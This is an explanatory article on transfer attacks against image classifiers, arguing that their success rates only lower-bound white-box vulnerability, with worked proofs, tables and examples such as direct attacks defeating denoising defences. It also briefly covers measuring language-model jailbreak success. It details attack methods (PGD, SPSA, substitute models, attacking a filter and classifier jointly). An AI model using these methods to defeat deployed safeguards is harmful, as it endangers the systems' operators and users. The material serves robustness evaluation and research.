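# Transfer attacks as lower bounds on white-box vulnerability

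## What a transfer attack is

A transfer attack is an attempt to make one machine-learning model fail with an input built against a different model. The attacker builds the input on a surrogate, a model to which they have full access, and then tries it unchanged on the target, the model they want to attack. Such inputs work surprisingly often. Attackers use them against systems whose inner workings they cannot see, and researchers use them to test how well a system resists attack.

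A tester usually wants to know the target's white-box vulnerability, which is the share of cases in which the best attacker with full access could find a permitted attack that succeeds. A transfer attack measures only the success rate of one batch of inputs made for another model. Most research on the gap between these two quantities concerns image classifiers, so the basic ideas are easiest to explain there.

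### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still get it right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and added a faint pattern to each. The altered photographs look the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled all the ones shown in the paper as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

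Random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the same researchers added so much noise that the digits became hard to read, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. With adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large, it got none right.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple reason why such small changes suffice. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker changes each value by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. This raises the sum by ε·m·n. A colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 pixel values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the sum.

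Without a limit, the attack would be trivial, since the attacker could swap the photograph for another. Researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. The most common rule is that no pixel value may change by more than ε (a bound in the ℓ∞ norm). Typical budgets are 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST, whose images are nearly pure black and white, and 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255 for photographs. Success rates mean little without the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could identify.

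Whether an attack is untargeted or targeted matters a good deal for transfer. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, as with the ostriches.

### Projected gradient descent

With full access to a model, the standard way to find adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). Ordinary training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights so that the loss, a number measuring how wrong the output is, goes down. PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image so that the loss goes up:

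1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel the direction in which the loss rises.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in that direction, ignoring how steep the slope is.
4. If a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the edge of the budget. This is the projection.
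5. Go back to step 2 and repeat for a set number of rounds. A thorough attacker also restarts from new random points and keeps the most damaging result.

In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

where L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and Π the projection. For a targeted attack the pixels move so as to lower the loss on the chosen label instead. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of size ε from the original image and stops.

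Measured accuracy depends on how many steps and restarts the attacker uses. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network that kept 93.2% accuracy against a single run of 40 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

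PGD also serves as the core of a defence, adversarial training. Before each training step the trainer runs PGD on the images against the network as it currently stands, and the network then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Formally, the trainer looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with their one-step attack, and the error rate on one-step adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large budgets, networks trained only on one-step attacks show no robustness to PGD at all. So a network can learn to resist the attack in front of it and little else.

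### What the attacker can see

PGD needs gradients, and computing them exactly requires the target's weights. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the target, including its weights. An attacker with grey-box access knows or can query part of the system, such as the classifier but not the filter that cleans its inputs. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the target's outputs.

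A black-box attacker may still know which defence the target uses and lack only its exact parameters, as Athalye and Carlini (2018) note in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. The three labels are coarse in other ways too. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by whether the attacker may query the target before committing to an input, how much each reply reveals (only the top label, a few scores or all of them), and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data.

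An attacker who can send images to the target and read back scores can estimate the gradient from how the scores change when an image is altered slightly, or try random changes and keep those that help. This is a direct attack because the target's replies guide the search, even though the attacker never sees the weights. A transfer attack does not use this feedback. Suya and colleagues classify attacks that combine the two as hybrids, for instance those that use a surrogate to find a good starting point and then query the target to complete the attack.

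### How researchers found transfer

Szegedy and colleagues expected each network to have its own weak points, produced by the accidents of its training. To check, they split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Digits altered to fool one network had a weak effect on a network of the same design trained on the other half, giving a 5.9% error rate, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they scaled the alterations up from an average of about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The larger alterations gave only 27% when transferred from the second network to the first. The alterations did transfer, but how well depended on their size and on which network served as the surrogate.

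Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with the same linear reasoning. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another. They tested this by comparing a deep network with a simple linear classifier on adversarial digits. When both models were wrong, their labels matched 84.6% of the time. The researchers did not claim that linearity explains every shared mistake.

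*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can build a surrogate, which the paper calls a substitute, without a large training set. The attacker collects a handful of images, gets the target's labels for them and trains a network on those labels. The attacker then uses that network to generate new images in the directions where its output changes fastest, gets the target's labels for those too, and repeats the cycle. Adversarial examples built on the finished substitute fooled a classifier hosted by MetaMind 84.24% of the time. This is not quite a pure transfer attack, because the surrogate was trained on the target's labels.

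In a companion study, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested whether attacks transfer between quite different kinds of model. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the digits they had altered to fool a logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Attacks transferred much less well to their neural network, which had error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the surrogate. They also trained logistic regression substitutes with only 800 queries each, and the resulting attacks caused misclassification rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. The two services had trained these models for the researchers' own accounts, which is an easier setting than an unknown company's product.

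Targeted attacks proved much harder to transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Untargeted examples built on one network made another fail on 61% to 95% of images. With targeted examples, the second network gave the attacker's chosen label in only 0% to 4% of cases. When each targeted example was built against four networks at once, the held-out fifth gave the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases, with somewhat larger distortions. Very small distortions were enough to fool the surrogate but transferred poorly.

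Their measurements complicate the linear explanation. On these larger networks, the gradients of different models were almost at right angles to one another, so the models did not share a single harmful direction in any simple sense. However, in the example they plotted, the boundaries around the region where each network gave the correct label did line up. That fits with untargeted attacks transferring easily, since they can succeed by leaving the region in any direction. Later work has made targeted transfer less difficult. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, achieved it even between models that had no categories in common.

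### The methods now

More than a hundred transfer methods for image classifiers have now been published. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) sort them into six groups in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Gradient-based methods change how the attack computes or accumulates its gradients, for instance by adding momentum to steady the search. Input-transformation methods resize, shift or otherwise vary the image before each gradient calculation. A third group replaces the usual loss with another objective, often one that disturbs the network's internal features rather than its final label. Model-related methods alter how signals pass through the surrogate. Ensemble methods attack several surrogates at once, as Liu and colleagues did, and generation-based methods train a separate network to produce the perturbations.

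Much of this effort goes into keeping an attack from fitting the surrogate too closely. The table gives some of the success rates that Wang and colleagues measured with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16 levels out of 255. VGG-16 is an older design of the same broad type as ResNet-50, while ViT is a vision transformer, with a quite different structure.

| Gradient-based method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
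|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM (ten steps) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM (ten steps with momentum) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| GRA (a later method) | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

I-FGSM is essentially PGD without the random start. It is about twice as effective as the one-step method on the surrogate but clearly worse on both of the other networks, so an attack's strength on the surrogate is a poor guide to how well it transfers. Even with the surrogate, target and budget fixed, the measured success rate on VGG-16 ranges from 36.5% to 84.6% depending on the method.

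### Why evaluators use transfer

The simplest reason to use a transfer attack is that the target's weights are often closed. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested the commercial image-recognition services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google, none of which lets outsiders compute a gradient. They tried 180 combinations of surrogate, training data and attack algorithm, and found that transfer did poorly on average, although some combinations succeeded consistently. They consider query-based attacks more powerful, but transfer attacks are cheaper and harder to notice because they need no information from the target.

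Transfer attacks can save computation even for testers who have the target model's weights. Attacking a large model directly takes many gradient computations for every input and every new version of the model, whereas an attack built once on a small surrogate can be used against any number of targets. Testers can therefore keep old attacks, run the same set against successive models, and compare the results.

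Some systems also have parts with no useful gradient, such as a decision tree or a filter that rounds off pixel values. PGD stalls on these, but a surrogate without them gives usable gradients. A surrogate also helps against gradient masking, where a defence spoils the gradients without removing the inputs that fool the model.

In all these uses, the tester measures a success rate on the target. A success shows that the target is at least that vulnerable, but a failure is harder to interpret because, as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) notes, success depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and the target are.

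Transfer attacks and direct attacks on the same network can give very different results. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly. Under seven-step PGD built on an ordinarily trained copy of the network, its accuracy was 86.0%. With the same budget, accuracy fell to 64.2% when the surrogate was an independently trained copy that had also gone through adversarial training, and to 50.0% when PGD ran on the network itself. A tester who had only the ordinary copy would correctly measure a loss of 1.3 percentage points from that transfer attack, but a direct attack causes a loss of 37.3.

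## Why a transfer result bounds vulnerability from one side only

The losses of 1.3 and 37.3 points are both correct measurements of Mądry and colleagues' network, but each measures only what one adversary achieved. White-box vulnerability depends on the most harmful input any adversary could have chosen. A short proof shows that, if the test meets four conditions, the measured loss can be lower than the vulnerability but not higher.

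### Adversarial risk and obscurity

Let N(x) be the set of permitted versions of an input x, for example all images within ε of a photograph. Let the loss L(θ, x′, y) be 1 if the model with weights θ gets x′ wrong and 0 if it gets x′ right. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues define the adversarial risk as the expected worst loss over permitted inputs:

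R(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in N(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

For a single image, the maximum is 1 if at least one permitted alteration makes the model misclassify it, and 0 otherwise. The white-box vulnerability, R, is the average of this maximum over the images that the model classifies correctly before the attack, and 1 − R is the robust accuracy on those images.

N(x) contains far too many images for anyone to try them all. A tester therefore picks an adversary f, which turns each image x into one altered image f(x), and measures the risk under that adversary:

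R̂(θ, f) = average over (x, y) of L(θ, f(x), y)

The proof that R̂ cannot exceed R takes three steps:

1. For every image, f(x) is a member of N(x).
2. The loss at one member of a set cannot exceed the largest loss over the whole set, so L(θ, f(x), y) ≤ max over x′ in N(x) of L(θ, x′, y).
3. This holds for every image, so it also holds for the averages: R̂(θ, f) ≤ R(θ).

The proof holds however the adversary chose f(x), whether by following the target's gradients, following a surrogate's gradients or picking at random.

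Uesato and colleagues call the difference R(θ) − R̂(θ, f) the model's obscurity to the adversary f. Obscurity is high when the model has many fooling inputs that this adversary fails to find, so the same model can be obscure to one adversary and not to another. Obscurity usually can't be computed exactly, because R can't, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound. For Mądry and colleagues' network, direct PGD lowered accuracy by 36.0 points more than transfer from the ordinary copy did, so the network's obscurity to that transfer attack is at least 36.0 points.

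Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of the error on new data, so a larger test set makes it more accurate, but measured adversarial risk is biased downwards however large the test set is. A tester using a direct attack can often reduce this bias with more steps and restarts. Even unlimited computation may not reduce it in a transfer attack, because a perfect search against the surrogate finds the worst input for the surrogate, which may not affect the target. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether a test would detect adversarial inputs if the model had any. They argue that many transfer tests would not, and they found one defence that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack but all of it to a direct one.

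### The simulation argument

An attacker who has the target's weights can ignore them, build the same inputs as a transfer attacker on the same surrogate, and submit them. The best attacker with full access therefore does at least as well as any transfer attacker. This argument doesn't depend on pixels or distances, so it also applies to text prompts.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) conclude in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that robustness to attackers with full access implies robustness to attackers without it, but not the reverse. This compares the best attackers of each type. A particular direct attack can still do worse than a transfer attack, which testers treat as a warning sign that the direct attack is not working properly.

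The simulation also requires "full access" to include everything the transfer attacker had, as well as the target's weights. The white-box attacker could not copy the attack if the transfer attacker trained the surrogate on private data, or used a month of computing time that the threat model does not allow the white-box attacker.

### Conditions for the bound

The altered inputs must stay within the perturbation budget for which the tester claims the bound. A success with changes of up to 8 brightness levels also counts at 16, but an image that fools the target at 16 may have no counterpart at 8. The budget must also use the same measure of distance. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, has separate CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for each pixel value and 0.5 in straight-line distance over all pixel values (the ℓ2 norm). A CIFAR-10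 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing every one by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Success under the per-pixel budget therefore gives no bound under the ℓ2 budget.

The success criterion must also match. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but not vice versa. The criterion also includes the number of tries, which matters a lot for language models because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. The comparison gave success rates of 89% for one jailbreak and 31% for another on the same model, but the 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request,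 while the 31% came from a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%, so a best-of-392 rate is not a lower bound on an attacker's success rate with one try.

When a person or another model has to judge whether an attack succeeded, the judge's errors can break the bound. Suppose the true success rate is s, the judge recognises a share t of real successes, and it wrongly counts a share u of failures as successes. The expected measured rate is then

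t·s + u·(1 − s)

If the judge marks a fraction u of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is u even when no attack works. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. A tester who knows u can correct the lower bound. The fraction of successful attacks that the judge marks as successes, t, cannot exceed 1, so the true rate is at least (measured rate − u)/(1 − u), apart from sampling error. With a measured rate of 18% and u = 5%, the bound is 13.7%.

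The tester must attack the target as its operator deploys it, with the same input filters, standing instructions and settings. Inputs that fool a bare classifier may fail once a filter has cleaned them. If the system uses randomness, the same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Croce and colleagues exclude such models from RobustBench, partly because randomness changes the definition of robust accuracy. The proof still works if the tester replaces the 0-or-1 loss with the probability of an error and the attacker commits to an input before the system draws its random numbers.

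Finally, the tester should count only inputs that the target handled correctly before the attack. Mądry and colleagues' network got 12.7% of images wrong without any attack. Its 50.0% accuracy under direct PGD corresponds to an attack success rate of 37.3/87.3, or about 43%, on the images it had got right, assuming the attack did not correct any of the others. Papers define success differently, as Carlini and colleagues note, and some count any change of label.

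### What direct attacks leave open

The proof also applies to direct attacks, so their success rates are only lower bounds too. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

Direct attacks have often missed much of a model's vulnerability. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and one tries random changes without using gradients. For 48 of the 49 defended models tested, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points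 in 8. In the one exception, the original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts and 200 steps and found robust accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did, so AutoAttack does not always reach the true minimum either.

Each success rate is only a lower bound, so two of them cannot rank two models. Suppose attacks fool model P on 18% of images and model Q on 30%. P's vulnerability could still be 90% and Q's exactly 30%. Croce and Hein report a reversal on CIFAR-10 between two attacks that had full access to the networks. Under the smallest-change attack, a network by Xiao and colleagues kept 79.28% accuracy, the same as with no attack, while one by Carmon and colleagues kept 60.12%. Under a version of PGD with practically the same budget, Xiao's network fell to 32.34% and Carmon's fell only to 59.54%.

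The surrogate's own vulnerability does not bound the target's in either direction, because the two models are different functions and nothing in the proof connects their worst inputs. Even a single attack's success rate can be higher or lower on the target than on the surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the ten-step attack succeeded far less often on the vision transformer than on its ResNet-50 surrogate, while the one-step attack succeeded slightly more often on VGG-16 than on that surrogate.

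### Combining several attacks

To see how a tester can combine results, suppose the target classifies 1,000 images correctly. The tester tries transfer attacks from two surrogates, A and B, and a direct attack, all with the same budget.

| Attack | Images fooled | Lower bound on vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from A | 180 | 18% |
| Transfer from B | 150 | 15% |
| Transfer from A or B | 240 | 24% |
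| Direct attack | 610 | 61% |
| Any of the above | 640 | 64% |

The transfer attacks overlap on 90 images, so together they succeed on 240 rather than 330. The direct attack missed 30 of those 240, so adding the transfer attacks raises the bound from 61% to 64%.

An attacker with full access can achieve the combined figure by running every attack on an image, checking each result on their own copy of the target and submitting one that works. This procedure produces a single permitted image for each original, so it counts as an adversary f and the proof applies to it. White-box vulnerability is therefore at least 64%.

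A blind attacker cannot check which version of an image fools the target. If they may submit only one version and cannot predict which surrogate will work, they do best by using A every time, which succeeds on 180 images. Choosing at random between A and B would give 165 on average. They could reach 240 if the system allowed two tries per image and one success was enough, but the tester should then report the result as a two-try rate. The 240 images still give a valid lower bound of 24% on white-box vulnerability, even though a blind attacker with one try could not count on fooling that many.

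Carlini and colleagues recommend this way of counting and call it the per-example attack success rate. In terms of accuracy, with c equal to 1 when the model still gets an image right and 0 when it does not, the tester reports

average over images x of [ min over attacks a of c(a(x)) ]

In the example, accuracy is 36% if an image counts as fooled when any attack succeeds, whereas the strongest single attack leaves 39%. Carlini and colleagues say that the two figures are often very close in practice. On Mądry and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack's four attacks separately left accuracies between 44.28% and 53.10%, and combining them image by image gave 44.04%. The difference can be larger when the attacks have different weaknesses.

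Combining attempts is riskier when the judge scoring them can make mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, independently each time, then a request with 50 failed responses has about a 39% chance of at least one recorded success.

### Certified robustness

Attacks can only raise the lower bound on vulnerability. An upper bound requires a proof, called a certificate, that some images have no fooling version within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model gets right and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy (*Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

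Interval bound propagation is one of the simpler ways to obtain a certificate:

1. Replace each pixel value v by the interval from v − ε to v + ε.
2. Work through the network layer by layer, computing the lowest and highest value that each unit could take given the intervals before it.
3. At the output, compare the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for every other label.

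If the correct label wins even in this comparison, no permitted change can alter the classification. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, because the intervals ignore how values depend on one another. For example, if two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) makes the general point that a loose method fails to certify some robust images.

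In the invented example, suppose a proof shows that 250 of the 1,000 images are robust. At most 750 can then be vulnerable, and the attacks have succeeded on 640, so vulnerability on this set lies between 64% and 75%. The other 110 images remain undecided. The target's obscurity is between 46 and 57 points to the transfer attack from A, and between 3 and 14 points to the direct attack. The tester can also check that no image is in both the 640 and the 250, since any overlap would point to a mistake in the proof, the scoring or the budget.

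Real networks can have much narrower or much wider ranges. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network to be easy to certify at a budget of 2/255. It classified 79.21% of unmodified images correctly and 68.39% under AutoAttack, and they could certify 65.08%. Its vulnerability is therefore between 13.7% and 17.8% of the images it classified correctly when unmodified.

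They trained that network using an adversarially trained "teacher" network, whose accuracy under attack was higher, at 72.41%. But their verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first 10 images they tried within 1,000 seconds, so they list its certified accuracy as approximately zero. The teacher may be more robust than its student or much less so. A tester could rank the two with certainty only if one network's certified accuracy exceeded the other's accuracy under attack.

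An upper and a lower bound apply to the same quantity only if they concern the same inputs and the same budget. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a classifier's accuracy under a transfer attack with its certified accuracy. The attack limited the change to each feature, while the certificates used the same number as a limit on ℓ2 distance. The attack figures also excluded inputs that the classifier already got wrong, while the certified figures included them. The two figures therefore do not bound a single quantity, unlike the 64% and 75% in the example. Accuracy under attack was higher in every comparison, by up to 30 points, but the researchers describe this only as a consistency check.

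### Sampling error

The range from 64% to 75% is exact for the 1,000 images in the test. A tester who wants to say something about other images of the same kind has to allow for the luck of the draw. If the tester picked the test images at random, a Clopper–Pearson interval does this without relying on a bell-curve approximation. For k successes in n trials, the ends of the 95% interval are:

- the lower end, the rate at which k or more successes would occur in 2.5% of samples
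- the upper end, the rate at which k or fewer successes would occur in 2.5% of samples

The transfer attack from A succeeded on 180 of 1,000 images, which gives an interval of 15.7% to 20.5%. To bound vulnerability, the tester takes the lower end of the interval for the 640 images on which some attack succeeded (60.9%) and the upper end of the interval for the 750 images without a certificate (77.7%). With at least 95% confidence, vulnerability on images of this kind lies between those two figures.

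The lower limit remains valid even if the tester tuned the attacks on those same 1,000 images. If the target has no randomness, each image either has a fooling version within the budget or does not, and tuning can only find more of the images that do. The interval for A is less robust, because if the tester tried many surrogates and reported the one that happened to do best on these images, 18% would probably overstate how well it would do on new ones.

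Suppose a transfer attack fails on all 300 images in a test. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is just under 1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that this attack succeeds less than 1% of the time on such images. If it failed on all of 3,000 images, the limit would be about 0.1%. But these limits apply to R̂, the risk under that one attack, and put no upper limit on R. Each of the 300 images could still have a version within the budget that fools the target but that the attack did not find, in which case the target's vulnerability on the test set would be 100%.

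## Input-cleaning defences tested with attacks on the bare classifier

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and place a filter in front of it that is meant to remove the attacker's changes from the image. The target is then the filter and the classifier together. Several teams tested such defences with attacks built on the classifier alone and reported that they were robust, but later direct attacks removed almost all of that robustness.

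### The guided denoiser

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) describe the winner of a 2017 defence competition, which cleaned images before classifying them. They began with an ordinary denoiser, a network trained to turn a noisy image into one as close as possible to the original, pixel by pixel. On attacked images with changes of up to 16 brightness levels, it reduced the average distance from the original from 0.0437 to 0.0164. The classifier still got only 13.8% of the cleaned images right, compared with 14.4% without the denoiser. The small remaining errors grew from layer to layer in the classifier, and by the top layer they were nearly as large as those from the uncleaned attack.

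The researchers therefore trained the denoiser on the classifier's response to the image:

1. Take an original image x and an attacked version x*.
2. Let the denoiser estimate the added noise and subtract it from x*, which gives a cleaned image x̂.
3. Run both x and x̂ through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and record its values at a layer near the output, f(x) and f(x̂).
4. Adjust the denoiser's weights to reduce the total absolute difference, L = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁.

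Their default version compares the logits, the scores the classifier gives each label before turning them into probabilities. The cleaned image only has to produce the same scores as the original, so it can look different. The guided denoiser's outputs contained more pixel noise than the attacked images. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser partly removes the attack and partly adds a helpful perturbation of its own.

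### Why they called the test white-box

They defended Inception v3, a standard network for ImageNet photographs. They built one set of test attacks, which they called white-box, using either a single step on Inception v3 alone or four steps on a group of three networks that included it. They built a second set, which they called black-box, on Inception v4, which they had kept out of the denoiser's training. The table gives the share of images that Inception v3 classified correctly.

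| Defence | No attack | "White-box", ε = 4 | "White-box", ε = 16 | "Black-box", ε = 4 | "Black-box", ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-trained denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

Liao and colleagues call an attack white-box when the model used to build it is the target or includes the target, and they take the target to be Inception v3 alone. But the system they were defending was the denoiser followed by Inception v3, and the attacks were built without the denoiser. Both test sets therefore measure transfer from a surrogate without the defence to a target with it. Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious", meaning that the attacker does not know about the defence, would be the correct term under an existing definition. They still claim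 robustness to white-box attacks in the abstract, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the claim.

The test was also easy because the denoiser had trained on 210,000 attacked images that included both kinds of attack in the "white-box" set, built on the same networks. Only the test photographs were new.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports a harder test, in which independent teams competed to fool the defences. The organisers ran every submitted attack on 5,000 secret images and then ran every defence on the results. The winning defence averaged four classifiers, each with its own guided denoiser. It faced 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks and scored 0.953 on a normalised scale, against 0.924 for the runner-up. The attackers could not design their images around a particular defence,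 so the score is good evidence of resistance to attackers who do not know the defence. Kurakin and colleagues note that defences of this type had already failed against attackers who knew about them, but that the winner showed they could work in the black-box case.

### Attacking the denoiser and classifier together

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* replicates the test with attacks on the bare classifier. At a budget of 2 brightness levels out of 255, the defended system kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, with the same budget, accuracy fell to 0%.

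The direct attack needed no new technique, because the denoiser is an ordinary network with usable gradients. If D is the denoiser and f the classifier, the gradient that PGD needs is

∇ₓ L(f(D(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = D(x)

where the matrix J(x) records how each pixel of the cleaned image responds to each pixel of the input. The gradient on the right-hand side gives the changes to the cleaned image that would most harm the classifier, and multiplying by J(x)ᵀ converts them into changes to the input. An attack on the bare classifier leaves out J(x) and also computes the classifier's gradient at the wrong image, the uncleaned one. It finds changes that would fool f if nothing altered them on the way.

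The denoiser's obscurity to this transfer attack, meaning the gap between its real and measured vulnerability, was therefore 75 points, the largest possible for a system with 75% accuracy under transfer. The result also covers the original paper's larger budgets of 4 and 16. Adding a filter can even make a system more vulnerable. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work by Gu and Rigazio on handwritten digits, in which a denoising network helped against attackers who ignored it but made the combined system more vulnerable to direct attack than the classifier alone.

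### JPEG compression, PixelDefend and random resizing

Uesato and colleagues applied the same check to three other defences. They used 1,000 images for each defence except PixelDefend, which was so slow to attack that they used 100.

| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy under transfer | Accuracy under direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 75% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 15% | 0% |
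| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 36% | 1% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 75% | about 10% |

JPEG compression rounds off fine detail in an image, and some of the attacker's changes disappear with it. The surrogate had no compression step, so the transfer attack had no reason to prefer changes that survive rounding. PGD stalls on the rounding, so Uesato and colleagues attacked the whole system with SPSA, a method that estimates a gradient from outputs alone:

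1. Choose a random pattern v that moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount δ.
2. Run the complete system on x + δv and on x − δv, and compare the losses.
3. Multiply v by the difference in loss divided by 2δ. A pattern that raises the loss gets a positive weight and its opposite a negative one.
4. Average the results over a large batch of patterns, step in the direction that makes the error worse, and return to the permitted budget.

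It doesn't matter whether the filter has a gradient, as long as the attacker can run it.

PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, a network trained to estimate how probable an image is under its training data. The defence searches near the input for a more probable image and passes that to the classifier. The transfer attack was computed on the undefended network, without this search. The original evaluation also included a gradient attack on the complete system, but the gradients nearly vanished as they passed back through the many steps of the search, and a one-step transfer attack lowered accuracy more. This suggested that the gradient attack was not working, and SPSA confirmed it by reducing accuracy from 75% to about 10%. SPSA was tested on 100 images, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 18%, so the small sample does not affect the conclusion.

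Random resizing is the only one of the four cases where the surrogate contained a version of the defence. The defended system resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it. The designers' strongest attack used a surrogate that averaged the classifier's predictions over 21 fixed combinations of size and padding. An image that fools the classifier under those 21 combinations can still fail under others. Uesato and colleagues drew new random sizes and paddings at each step of their attack and followed the gradient of the average loss, and accuracy fell from 36% to 1%.

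On ImageNet, the transfer results of 75%, 36% and 15% suggest large differences in robustness, whereas the direct results of 0%, 1% and 0% show almost none. Guided denoising was better than JPEG at disrupting attacks made for the bare classifier, but on these images it was no better at removing the inputs that fool the system.

They found the same pattern in a detector that used a PixelCNN to flag improbable images. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of normal images, it caught 99.7% of adversarial images from an attacker who ignored it. When the attacker looked for images that were both misclassified and probable, the detector caught none. Direct attacks were less successful against an adversarially trained network, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD and 51% under SPSA at ε = 8. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

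### Stronger transfer attacks on the same kinds of defence

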